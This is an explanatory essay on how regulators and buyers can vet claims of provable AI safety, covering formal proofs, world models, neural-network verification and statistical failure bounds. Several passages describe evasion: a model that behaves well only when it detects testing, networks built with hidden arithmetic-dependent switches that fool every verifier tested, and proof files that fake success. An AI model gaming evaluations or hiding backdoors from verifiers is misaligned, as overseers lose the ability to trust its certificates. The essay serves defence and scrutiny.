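# How non-expert regulators and buyers can vet claims of provable AI safety

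## What "provably safe" can mean and who has to judge it

Provable AI safety is the attempt to support claims about how an AI system behaves with mathematical proof, or with a calculated limit on how often the system fails. Most developers today rely on tests instead. The idea comes from formal verification, a branch of computer science in which people describe exactly what a program must do and then prove that it does so in every case the description covers. The method has worked on conventional software. Between 2012 and 2017 the American defence research agency DARPA ran HACMS, a programme whose teams built verified flight-control software, including some for a manned helicopter. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme in the field, recalls in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that expert attackers could not break it. She also reports that verifying seL4, an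 operating-system core of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years.

AI has begun to reduce the work of writing proofs. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than twelve thousand specifications on which off-the-shelf models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. As proofs get easier to produce, more products will probably come with one. Many of the people who must decide how much to rely on them, such as hospital boards, procurement officers and regulators drafting licence conditions, will be unable to read them. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, proposed in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. An official would then have to decide whether a given bound was good enough.

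### Four claims behind one word

Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a tool that reads patient records and proposes drug doses, and says the tool is safe. That claim may mean any of four things.

"Provably safe" may mean that testers saw no failure. That claim covers only past tests, and its value depends on how many cases the testers tried and how hard they looked for failures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

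"Provably safe" may mean that the tool passed an evaluation, in which somebody chose a set of tasks and a pass mark, and the tool reached that mark. A tool that passes can still fail many tasks (a 95% pass mark allows one failure in twenty), and the result covers only the kinds of task in the set.

The vendor may be forecasting that the tool will behave safely in use. Test results support that forecast only if the wards where the hospital installs the tool resemble the test conditions and continue to do so. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in. That record suggests a low failure rate, but the rate could rise once other motorists get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

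The claim may instead be that the tool cannot fail. Ordinary testing cannot establish this for a system with more possible inputs than anyone could try. A proof can, but only for failures that somebody has defined in advance. For example, a tool proven never to recommend more than the maximum dose of paracetamol may still recommend it for the wrong patient.

A brochure can use "safe", "assured" or "verified" for all four claims, so a buyer can reasonably ask which one the vendor would put in a contract. If the vendor's answer moves from "cannot fail" to "performed very well in our tests", the vendor probably has test results rather than a proof.

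The same dosing tool can illustrate the terms that such a conversation needs.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The precise statement of what a system must do, against which someone makes a proof | The doses that the tool proposes for one patient never exceed 4 grams of paracetamol in any 24 hours. |
| Assumption | Anything a proof or a statistical bound takes as given and does not establish | The record lists every dose the patient has already had. |
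| Formal guarantee | A claim that a stated property follows by mathematical proof from stated assumptions | If the record is complete, no input can make the tool break the 4-gram limit. |
| Statistical guarantee | A claim that a failure rate lies below a stated figure, with a stated confidence, under stated conditions | On wards like those in the trial, fewer than one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, with 95% confidence. |
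| Scope | The exact version, configuration, inputs and use to which a claim applies | The claim covers version 3.2 with default settings, for adult inpatients only. |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | A dossier argues that the proof, the trial and a pharmacist's check of every proposal together make the tool safe enough for adult wards. |

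A computer program can check the steps of a formal proof, and standard arithmetic turns a count of tests into a statistical bound. Neither shows whether the assumptions are true. In the example, when the nurse forgets to enter a dose, the formal guarantee fails even though the proof is still correct.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

The dosing limit is a modest property. David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, have a much larger ambition. They argue that developers of powerful AI should have to show that it is safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do, and that tests alone cannot show this. A model might even detect the test environment and behave well only there. The group proposes "guaranteed safe AI", a family of methods with three components.

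A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Without a world model, a specification can only relate inputs to outputs, as in "Never propose more than 4 grams." "Never harm a patient" concerns what happens after the output, so proving it requires a model of how outputs affect patients.

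The certificate can take several forms. The strongest is a proof that the system satisfies the specification for all inputs. A weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. Where neither is available, the definition also accepts an estimate of such a limit, provided the estimate converges on the right value with more computation. The word "guarantee" can therefore cover an estimate that would be right after unlimited computation but may be inaccurate on the day of purchase.

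Dalrymple and colleagues also grade the other two components, the world model and the specification. The world-model scale runs from no model at all (level 0) through a trained black-box simulator (level 1) and causal models that human experts have fully audited (level 3) to models with a proven link to the laws of physics (level 4). The specification scale includes rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets (level 2), hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties (level 3) and, at the top, a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context (level 7). Someone who cannot follow the proof can still ask where a product falls on these scales and who did the auditing.

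A footnote in the paper shows how an imperfect world model weakens even a flawless proof. If the proof covers *n* steps of operation and the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the system satisfies its specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand, that minimum is about 90% over a thousand steps and about 37% over ten thousand. The true probability may be much higher, but the proof supports only the minimum, and the value of ε has to come from outside the proof.

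### The dispute over modelling the world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with roughly a million users, criticizes this part of the proposal. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification and wants it to be among the methods used, but thinks many papers overclaim. He objects first that even a small language model has a few billion numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and that a proof that treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact reaches irrelevant conclusions. His second objection is to a proposal by Tegmark and a co-author that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that each sequence they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that biologists do not know what much of the human body's own genetic material does, so nobody could write the model. He also objects that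 the three-part scheme only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather see that effort go into analyzing the threats directly.

Other critics add that even a good model can't predict what will happen to a particular body or city without measurements of its present state that nobody has. Social harms seem even harder to predict, because whether a chatbot's answer misleads anyone depends on who reads it and what they do with it.

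The proposal's defenders have answers to these objections, some stronger than others. The objection about size applies only in part, since the verifier may check the system's output rather than its internal workings. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection about ignorance by arguing that a model need not be exact so long as it errs on the side of caution. It can allow for a range of human behaviour, with the proof covering every case in that range. A DNA screen built on this principle might refuse every sequence that could conceivably help a virus enter a human cell, even if that meant blocking some useful gene therapies. This approach works where the cautious version of the product is still worth having, but it covers only the routes to harm that the modellers thought of.

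They also argue that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect those beliefs. This seems right, and it may be the best thing about the approach for an outsider. They suggest that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because such a model might exist inside a machine and be useless to an auditor, and they themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable.

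The two sides disagree less about open-ended products than the titles of their work suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues describe specifications as routine for automated controllers and often achievable for ordinary software, and their example of a hard case is a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. A claim that a general-purpose assistant is "provably safe" therefore deserves more suspicion than the same claim about a network filter or a motor controller.

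Regulators and buyers also need to know whether a certificate applies to the product they are assessing. A customer who uses an AI system over the internet cannot see which system is running. Ammann treats this problem as unsolved, though she co-authored the proposal. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for her programme, she writes that outsiders need good reason to trust that a proof applies to the system in question and not to another one. She also expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

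### Where the British programme stands

That programme is the main public test of these ideas in Britain. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, backs it with £59 million. Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* describes the original aim as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like those expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

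The aim has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had stopped the competition for an £18 million machine-learning strand because general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and a dedicated team no longer seemed worth the money. Ammann, who succeeded him, says the aim also changed because timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking formal models, and later chose cybersecurity as their first application. The programme ends in late 2027.

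As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Energy grids and clinical trials are still listed as possible uses, but ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for such physical applications. None of this work certifies that a general-purpose AI system is harmless, and a vendor who cites the programme as evidence that such certificates are available is overstating what it has shown.

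ARIA's funding terms are more useful to a buyer. In its open call, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asks for security properties with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate red team (hired attackers) tries to break each verified system. If a funder of formal proof wants both written assumptions and attacks by a red team, a buyer can reasonably ask for them too.

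### What one vendor promises now

Vendors already promise provable results. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, which use formal logic to compare a language model's answers with documented rules, such as a bank's lending policy. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the feature has "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and gives "mathematically rigorous guarantees". AWS repeated the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Another Amazon article, carried by the Hong Kong training body HKU SPACE AI Hub as *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, refers to "provably correct, auditable results".

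The 99% figure is a claim about performance in an evaluation. "Up to" makes it a best case, and it predicts a particular bank's results only if that bank's rules and questions resemble those in the test. "Mathematically rigorous guarantees" and "provably correct" are claims that something cannot fail. The announcement makes both kinds of claim, but they can hardly describe the same thing, because a valid proof always holds. Probably, the logical comparison is provably correct, but the translation of everyday language into logic can go wrong. If so, the formal guarantee covers only the comparison, while the customer's result depends on both steps.

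At 99% accuracy, a firm that checks 10,000 answers a day would get about 100 wrong verdicts a day. Accuracy at detecting *correct* responses also doesn't show how many incorrect ones are missed, which is the number a compliance officer needs. A customer can fairly ask for that number, the size and origin of the test set, and the name of whoever confirmed that the formal rules match the written policy. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), an Amazon article, acknowledges that the method needs precise, formal rules and does not suit ambiguous situations or decisions that call for human judgement. The contract should state these limits next to the 99% figure.

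### Why the buyer is in a weak position

The vendor knows how many tests it ran, which ones it left out of the brochure and which assumptions its engineers argued about, but the buyer sees only what the vendor chooses to show. In many markets experience corrects this, because a bad car breaks down and its owner tells the neighbours. Economists use the term "credence goods" for products whose quality customers cannot judge even after using them, such as a surgeon's advice to operate. Safety against rare failures is close to a credence good, because buyers of poor systems, like buyers of sound ones, will usually see a year pass without a failure.

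Suppose a vendor promises that its system fails at most once in a million uses, but it actually fails once in a hundred thousand. An office that uses it 50 times a day will use it about 18,000 times a year. If the promise were true, the office would have a 98% chance of getting through the first year without a failure. At the actual rate, which is ten times worse, the chance is still 83%. The first failure would take more than five years on average, and by then the vendor may have replaced the version the office bought and the official who approved it may have moved on.

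## What a machine-checked proof shows and what it leaves to trust

A buyer can learn little about rare failures from a year without any. A proof can cover cases that no customer will meet for decades, and someone other than the vendor can recheck it. In a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof checker has confirmed every step. Lean and Rocq, two languages in which people and AI systems write such proofs, each include a proof checker. Once the checker accepts a proof, the theorem almost certainly follows from its definitions and assumptions, but the buyer still has to find out whether the theorem describes the product.

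### From requirement to running product

Suppose a hospital wants software that lists the patients waiting for surgery, most urgent first. The list that appears on the ward's screen depends on a specification, a mathematical model of the program, the proof, the checker, the compiled program and the computer itself. A mistake in almost any of these can make the list wrong even if the proof is valid.

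Mistakes can enter when the vendor's engineers translate an English requirement into a formal specification. For example, they might translate "most urgent first" as "in increasing order of priority number". Some hospitals use 1 for the most urgent patients and others use it for the least urgent, so if the engineers guess wrong, the software puts the sickest people at the bottom of the list. The proof checker cannot detect this error because it works only on the formal text. A nurse who uses the list could spot it quickly if someone showed her the specification in plain words.

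The specification may also require too little. If it requires only that the numbers on the list never decrease, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, since an empty list has no two entries out of order. The engineers must also require that every patient in the input appears exactly once in the output. Even then, a program that runs forever without returning a list may meet the specification, because many specifications restrict only the answers a program gives.

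Even in serious work, a proved theorem can hold for a system that does nothing. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Under its main theorem, if the user types "echo hello world", the machine can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem does not require the machine to print anything, so a dead machine would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point this out, and note that anyone can start the system, type the command and see that it answers.

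The next gap is between the program and the mathematical model used in the proof. Whole numbers have no upper limit in mathematics, but in many programs they stop at 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to that produces a negative number. Jon Bentley proved a search routine correct in a well-known textbook. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, a Google engineer, reported that the routine failed for this reason on lists of about a billion entries. Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had the same fault.

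AI makes such models easy to produce, which adds a risk. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that when an AI system reads a program and writes a Lean model of it, the model is only an interpretation. It may leave out what the program does after an error, and every proof about the model will still pass the proof checker. They prefer a translator that follows fixed rules. Engineers can check the model with less effort by running it and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their advice is sound, and a buyer can easily ask whether anyone has made the comparison.

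A compiler then turns the source code into machine instructions. Compilers have bugs, so a theorem about the source code may not hold for the file that the customer installs. Several teams avoided this problem in 2026 by proving theorems about the compiled file. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents such a proof for a complete program on x86, a widely used instruction set. Leip argues that this greatly reduces the trusted base, meaning the software, hardware and assumptions that must be right for the proof to hold of the real product. The compiler is no longer part of that base, and one model of the machine works for programs in many languages. But the proof covers only one exact file, so somebody has to establish the theorem again after each update.

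The lowest layer is the hardware, which the proof includes only as a description. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official model of RISC-V, an open chip design, and found a bug in that model. They had to write the descriptions of memory and disks themselves. A real chip can behave differently from its description, and attackers look for such differences. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

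Even at this depth, the result has limits that the phrase "verified operating system" would hide. For example, the xv6 theorem does not rule out one program leaking data to another. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop speaking of "formally verified software" and to say which properties of which object they have verified. Buyers can use this as a first test in a sales meeting, since a vendor with a real proof should be able to finish the sentence "We proved that this file never ..."

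### Why a third party can rerun the check

A proof is easier to check than to find. Multiplication is similar: confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds, but finding those two factors from 8,051 alone takes much longer because most guesses fail. Someone looking for a proof must choose at every step among a huge number of moves, most of which lead nowhere. In the finished proof, each step refers to a rule and to earlier results, so the checker only has to confirm that the rule applies.

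Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much easier it can be to read a claim than to check its proof. Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote down the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, and experts needed months to verify its 129 pages. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the company's AI model Claude wrote a machine-checked version in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. A sceptic needs to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses, and can leave the rest to the checker.

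It doesn't matter much who or what wrote a machine-checked proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it's fine for a language model to produce nonsense, since the checker will reject every invalid proof. Buyers can hire a university group or a verification firm to rerun the check without relying on the vendor's staff.

The part that people must read is longer for software. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that readers have to trust. At 50 lines a page, someone qualified still has to read 520 pages, compared with 130,000 pages for the proof.

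Kleppmann also calls it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker, because the checker is small and itself verified. That is fair for the core of a good checker, though not every core has been completely verified, but it is less true of the surrounding software. A Lean file can run its own code while the computer processes it, so a dishonest author could make it produce a meaningless success message. Lean's developers offer a tool called comparator to guard against this. The reviewer supplies the intended theorem, and the tool checks that the submitted files prove exactly that theorem from permitted axioms. Keles reports that comparator is becoming the standard way to validate a new Lean proof, so a reviewer should use it, or something equivalent, instead of the vendor's own script.

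Rerunning the proof check cannot show whether priority 1 means "urgent" or whether the description of the chip matches the chip. The hospital's staff can answer the first question, but the second takes a hardware specialist. A rerun also doesn't show whether the hospital has installed the file named in the theorem. Anyone can check that by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file changes its fingerprint.

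### Axioms, unfinished steps and vacuous proofs

An axiom is a statement that a proof uses without proving it. Every proof needs some, and most work in Lean relies on up to three standard ones that specialists accept. But an author can add another in a single line. For example, an author could declare as an axiom that the sorting program is correct, then cite that axiom as the proof, and the checker would accept it.

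Unfinished steps work in much the same way. People writing a proof mark gaps with a placeholder, "sorry" in Lean or "admit" in Rocq, and continue as if the gaps were filled. Lean accepts such a file with a warning. This is legitimate in a draft, but a theorem that looks finished may depend on a gap in another file, which a search for the placeholder could miss.

Lean and Rocq each have a command ("#print axioms" and "Print Assumptions", respectively) that lists every axiom a theorem depends on across all the files, including any steps left unproved. The list is often a few lines long. A buyer can ask for it and have an independent reviewer explain each line. A vendor that can't supply the list within a day or two probably has no finished proof.

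The list will not expose a vacuous proof, which the checker accepts although it establishes nothing useful. A statement of the form "whenever A holds, B holds" is false only if A holds in some case where B does not. If A can never hold, no such case exists, so the statement is true whatever B is. Tolmach and Klaus cite an example from a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The testers supplied a deliberately false statement: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) One system's translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the condition 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable.

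The same thing can happen by accident in a product. For example, one file in the proof for a drug-dosing tool might restrict it to patients over 18, while another, left over from a children's version, restricts it to patients under 12. No patient meets both conditions, so the vendor could prove that the tool never exceeds 4 grams of paracetamol a day, or 4 milligrams, or any other limit.

Two demonstrations can help a non-expert here. The vendor can present one realistic patient for whom all the assumptions hold at once. It can also deliberately break the tool, for instance by letting it propose a dose of 40 grams, and run the proof again. If the checker still accepts the proof, the theorem doesn't show that the tool respects the dose limit.

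### Two old objections

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs about programs do not earn trust the way mathematical proofs do. In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem only as colleagues read its proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which tends to expose errors. They thought nobody would do this for a proof about a program, because such proofs are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to a verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED", and they saw little reason for him to believe it. They also expected specifications of real software to be about as complicated as the software and no easier to get right.

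Proof checkers have largely resolved the complaint about reading proofs. A checker applies the same rules to every line, and a sceptic can write a second checker and compare the results. The complaint about specifications remains much stronger. As Keles points out, well-known verified systems such as the seL4 operating-system core earned their reputation through peer review and because other people built on them, and even they had bugs. He guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold. Most of those specifications will never get that kind of scrutiny. It is therefore worth asking a vendor who outside the company has read the specification, and whether anyone has relied on it for their own work.

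The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that proofs deal with abstract objects, while a running program is a physical process, and only observation can support claims about physical processes. He concluded that no proof can guarantee how a real machine will perform, even in theory. Ten computer scientists replied with a letter calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". A calmer reply was that competent practitioners had never claimed to prove anything about physical hardware. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also reasons about a model, and the calculation is still considered useful. John Dobson and Brian Randell, writing in 1989, were more sympathetic to Fetzer and worried that the public image of verification differed from what specialists privately knew.

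That worry seems justified. Fetzer gave a good reason to distrust the word "guaranteed" when the listener thinks it covers the machine, but no good reason to stop proving things about programs. Within three years, such claims about a British microprocessor called VIPER led to a lawsuit.

### Proofs about neural networks

People write the instructions in an ordinary program for reasons, and a proof can use those reasons. A trained neural network consists mostly of numbers that nobody chose individually, so a verifier has to work out from those numbers which outputs are possible.

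A small network shows why this is hard. It has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and its output is max(0, x − y) + max(0, y). The operation max(0, ...) replaces negative numbers with zero and is common in real networks. Suppose the output sets a motor's speed and must never exceed 1.

The output never exceeds 1. If x is at least as large as y, the first term is x − y and the second is y, so they add up to x, which is at most 1. If x is smaller than y, the first term is 0 and the output is y, which is also at most 1.

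The simplest automatic method, interval bounds, calculates each part's lowest and highest values separately. The difference x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the first term is at most 1. The second term is also at most 1. Adding these limits proves that the output never exceeds 2, which is true but useless to the motor's owner. The method doesn't account for both terms containing the same y, which prevents them from reaching 1 together. The first can reach 1 only when y is 0, and the second only when y is 1.

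Verifiers recover some of this information by splitting the problem into parts. With the range of y cut in half, the interval method proves a limit of 1.5 on each half. Ten slices lower the limit to 1.1, and a hundred lower it to 1.01. Splitting on whether x − y is positive works better, because it reproduces the argument above and gives exactly 1 after two cases. But every further max(0, ...) in a network can double the number of cases, so thirty of them can produce over a billion. The best tools combine such splits with tighter bounds but still run out of time on many problems.

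A verifier can therefore return one of three results: the property holds, the property fails (with an input that shows it), or unknown. A network with an "unknown" result may still be safe, as the motor example shows. But a vendor that reports 400 proven cases should also report how many it attempted.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the annual competition for these tools, lists networks that range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. A network's inclusion does not mean that any tool solved every problem on it in the time allowed. The largest is an image classifier, and some of the problems on it concern a change to a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. One set of problems uses two image-recognition transformers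 that the designers shrank to between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. A vendor who claims a proof about the inner workings of a large language model, which has billions of parameters, is claiming something far beyond these benchmarks and should expect to explain how it was done.

The properties are narrow too. For those two transformers, the tools try to prove that the network gives a picture the same label if each colour value changes by at most 1/255. Proving that a label is stable does not show that it is correct, and the networks label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. The proofs also cover only the pictures somebody chose to check.

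Regulators and buyers must also trust the verifiers, which are much larger programs than the core of a proof checker. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict and awards 10 for a right one. A tool that reports a failure must supply the input that caused it, which the organizers then run through the network. The rules require no comparable evidence when a tool reports that a property holds. A buyer can partly make up for this by asking for confirmation from a second verifier written by a different team.

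Even a correct verdict may concern a slightly different network from the one the customer runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) starts from the fact that computers store only a limited number of digits. In a common number format, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ can give 0, because the 1 gets lost. Subtracting before adding gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order of such operations, and so the answer, from one run to the next. Verifiers prove facts about the network as it would run with exact arithmetic, and Hatfield-Dodds objected to this mismatch with the network actually in use.

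Szász and colleagues showed that this matters by building networks with a hidden switch that responds to the order or precision of the arithmetic. In exact arithmetic the networks behave well, but on the targeted hardware and software they can misclassify most inputs. Every verifier the researchers tested missed the switch. They explain that more precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help unless the deployed network used it too. Because these networks were sabotaged, the experiment does not show that ordinary networks often violate their certificates. The result matters most to buyers whose supplier may have tampered with the network, or whose proven margin is very thin. In either case, the certificate should name the chip, number format and software on which the network will run, and the verifier should have accounted for them.

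### A result with its limits stated

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, published a large result that shows how a vendor can state the scope of a claim. They began with fuzz tests, which run a program on many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on widely used open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

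EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, the places where a test hands data to a library. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, running on models of a RISC-V processor and Linux behaviour. Rocq's checker confirmed the proofs, and the work took a few weeks.

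A reader who knows no mathematics can tell from that description what the theorem leaves out. An image library could display the wrong picture, or crash when a program calls it through another entry point, and still satisfy the theorem. A company that runs the same library on an x86 server uses a different compiled file, which the theorem does not cover. Claude also repaired bugs along the way, and a proof about the repaired code does not apply to the old version that some customers still have.

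It would have been misleading to describe the result as "123 libraries formally verified." According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing proofs for targets that needed no code changes, parts of the trusted base, and specifications for targets it could not prove, and has invited others to verify the work. The unproved targets are especially useful to outsiders because they show what the method could not handle. However, the release is selective, so outsiders may be unable to recheck all 239 results. Keles puts the whole proof at a billion lines, and rerunning even part of it could take considerable computing power.

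### What to request from a vendor

A buyer of the dosing tool can ask for a claim worded like this: "In version 3.2, the file with this fingerprint never proposes more than 4 grams of paracetamol for one patient in any 24 hours, provided the record lists every dose already given and the processor behaves as its published model describes. The proof uses these axioms and has no unfinished steps. You can rebuild it with these instructions."

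An independent reviewer should translate the formal theorem into plain English without seeing the brochure, so that the people who will use the product can compare the translation with what they wanted. This is probably the most useful check for the money, since it catches both priority numbers in reverse order and a specification that an empty list would satisfy.

A buyer should get a complete list of the proof's assumptions, with a note on who has checked each one and how the buyer would notice if it stopped being true. A hospital can check an assumption like "the record lists every dose", for instance by auditing a sample of records every month. It can't audit "the environment behaves as expected", so the vendor should replace that with something more specific.

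The exact versions of the product file, proof checker and libraries also need to be specified, as do the hardware and number format for a neural network. The contract should either require the vendor to rerun the proof on each updated file before delivery or provide that the claim lapses until the vendor does so.

The buyer should ask for all the files and instructions that a reviewer needs to repeat the check on a computer the vendor does not control. Some vendors will object that the source code is secret. A confidentiality agreement with the reviewer usually resolves this, and a proof about the compiled file may not require the source. If the vendor still refuses, the buyer has only the vendor's word that the proof exists, and should give that claim no more weight than any other sales claim.

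## What a statistical guarantee shows and how much testing it needs

A vendor without proof that a failure is impossible may still be able to offer a statistical guarantee that the failure is rare. The arithmetic is simple, but the true failure rate can be far above the stated figure if one of the guarantee's conditions does not hold.

### The rule of three

Suppose the vendor of the drug-dosing tool tries it on 300 randomly chosen patient records, and a pharmacist finds nothing wrong with any of the doses it proposes. The tool may still fail on other records. If it failed on 1% of records, its chance of getting each one right would be 0.99, and its chance of getting all 300 right would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A worse tool would be even less likely to pass. The vendor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

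The same reasoning works for any number of tests. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent tests, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

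Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out only injury rates above 3%.

For an AI system, 10,000 clean tests support the claim "below 3 in 10,000". Rarer failures need far more tests.

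| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence | Clean tests needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

A buyer who sees an error rate below 1 in 100,000, such as the one Pieces Technologies advertised for its hospital software, can start by asking whether anyone ran 300,000 tests.

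A test with a few failures can still support a claim, but with a higher limit. The 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two, so one failure in 10,000 tests still supports "below 4.7 in 10,000". The rule also works for parts of a test. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, applies it to separate age and sex groups. If only 200 of the 10,000 records came from patients with kidney disease, with no failures among them, the result for those patients is "below 1.5%", however good the overall result is.

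"95% confidence" describes the test method: a system with a failure rate above the bound would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below the bound. A buyer who knows that the vendor's last three products failed has good reason to think the chance is lower.

### When the scorer misses failures

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarize medical trials, suggests asking of any report of zero harm how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The rule of three accounts only for the number of tests. In AI testing, another program usually checks the answers, because reading 10,000 of them is tedious.

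If that scorer misses half of all failures, the upper bound doubles. A tool that fails on 6 records in 10,000 will seem to fail on 3, so 10,000 tests without a recorded failure can rule out only true rates above 6 in 10,000. In general, the corrected bound is the original bound divided by the share of failures the scorer catches. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a formula that also allows for false alarms. If the scorer catches a share c of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good answers, a true failure rate of α produces a recorded rate of f + (c − f) × α.

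Commonly used scorers do miss this much. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight of them on identical outputs from two language models. One of the researchers read 1,040 responses and judged 48 harmful. One scorer missed 21 of these and another missed 35, which would multiply the bound by about 1.8 and 3.7. Only one person labeled the responses, so other readers might get somewhat different numbers. The scorer that missed 35 has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its misses were answers to requests for misinformation. Running more tests would not help with a kind of failure the scorer does not check for.

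*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested scorers by planting errors in the logs of AI agents that work with patient records. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38 logs in which the agent ordered something without first making a required laboratory check. AI judges given only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct logs and could not tell a faulty log from a correct one with the same answer. They did much better when also given the agent's actions and the data it had received. AI judges combined with a rule-based checker that had the full patient record caught 97% of the planted errors.

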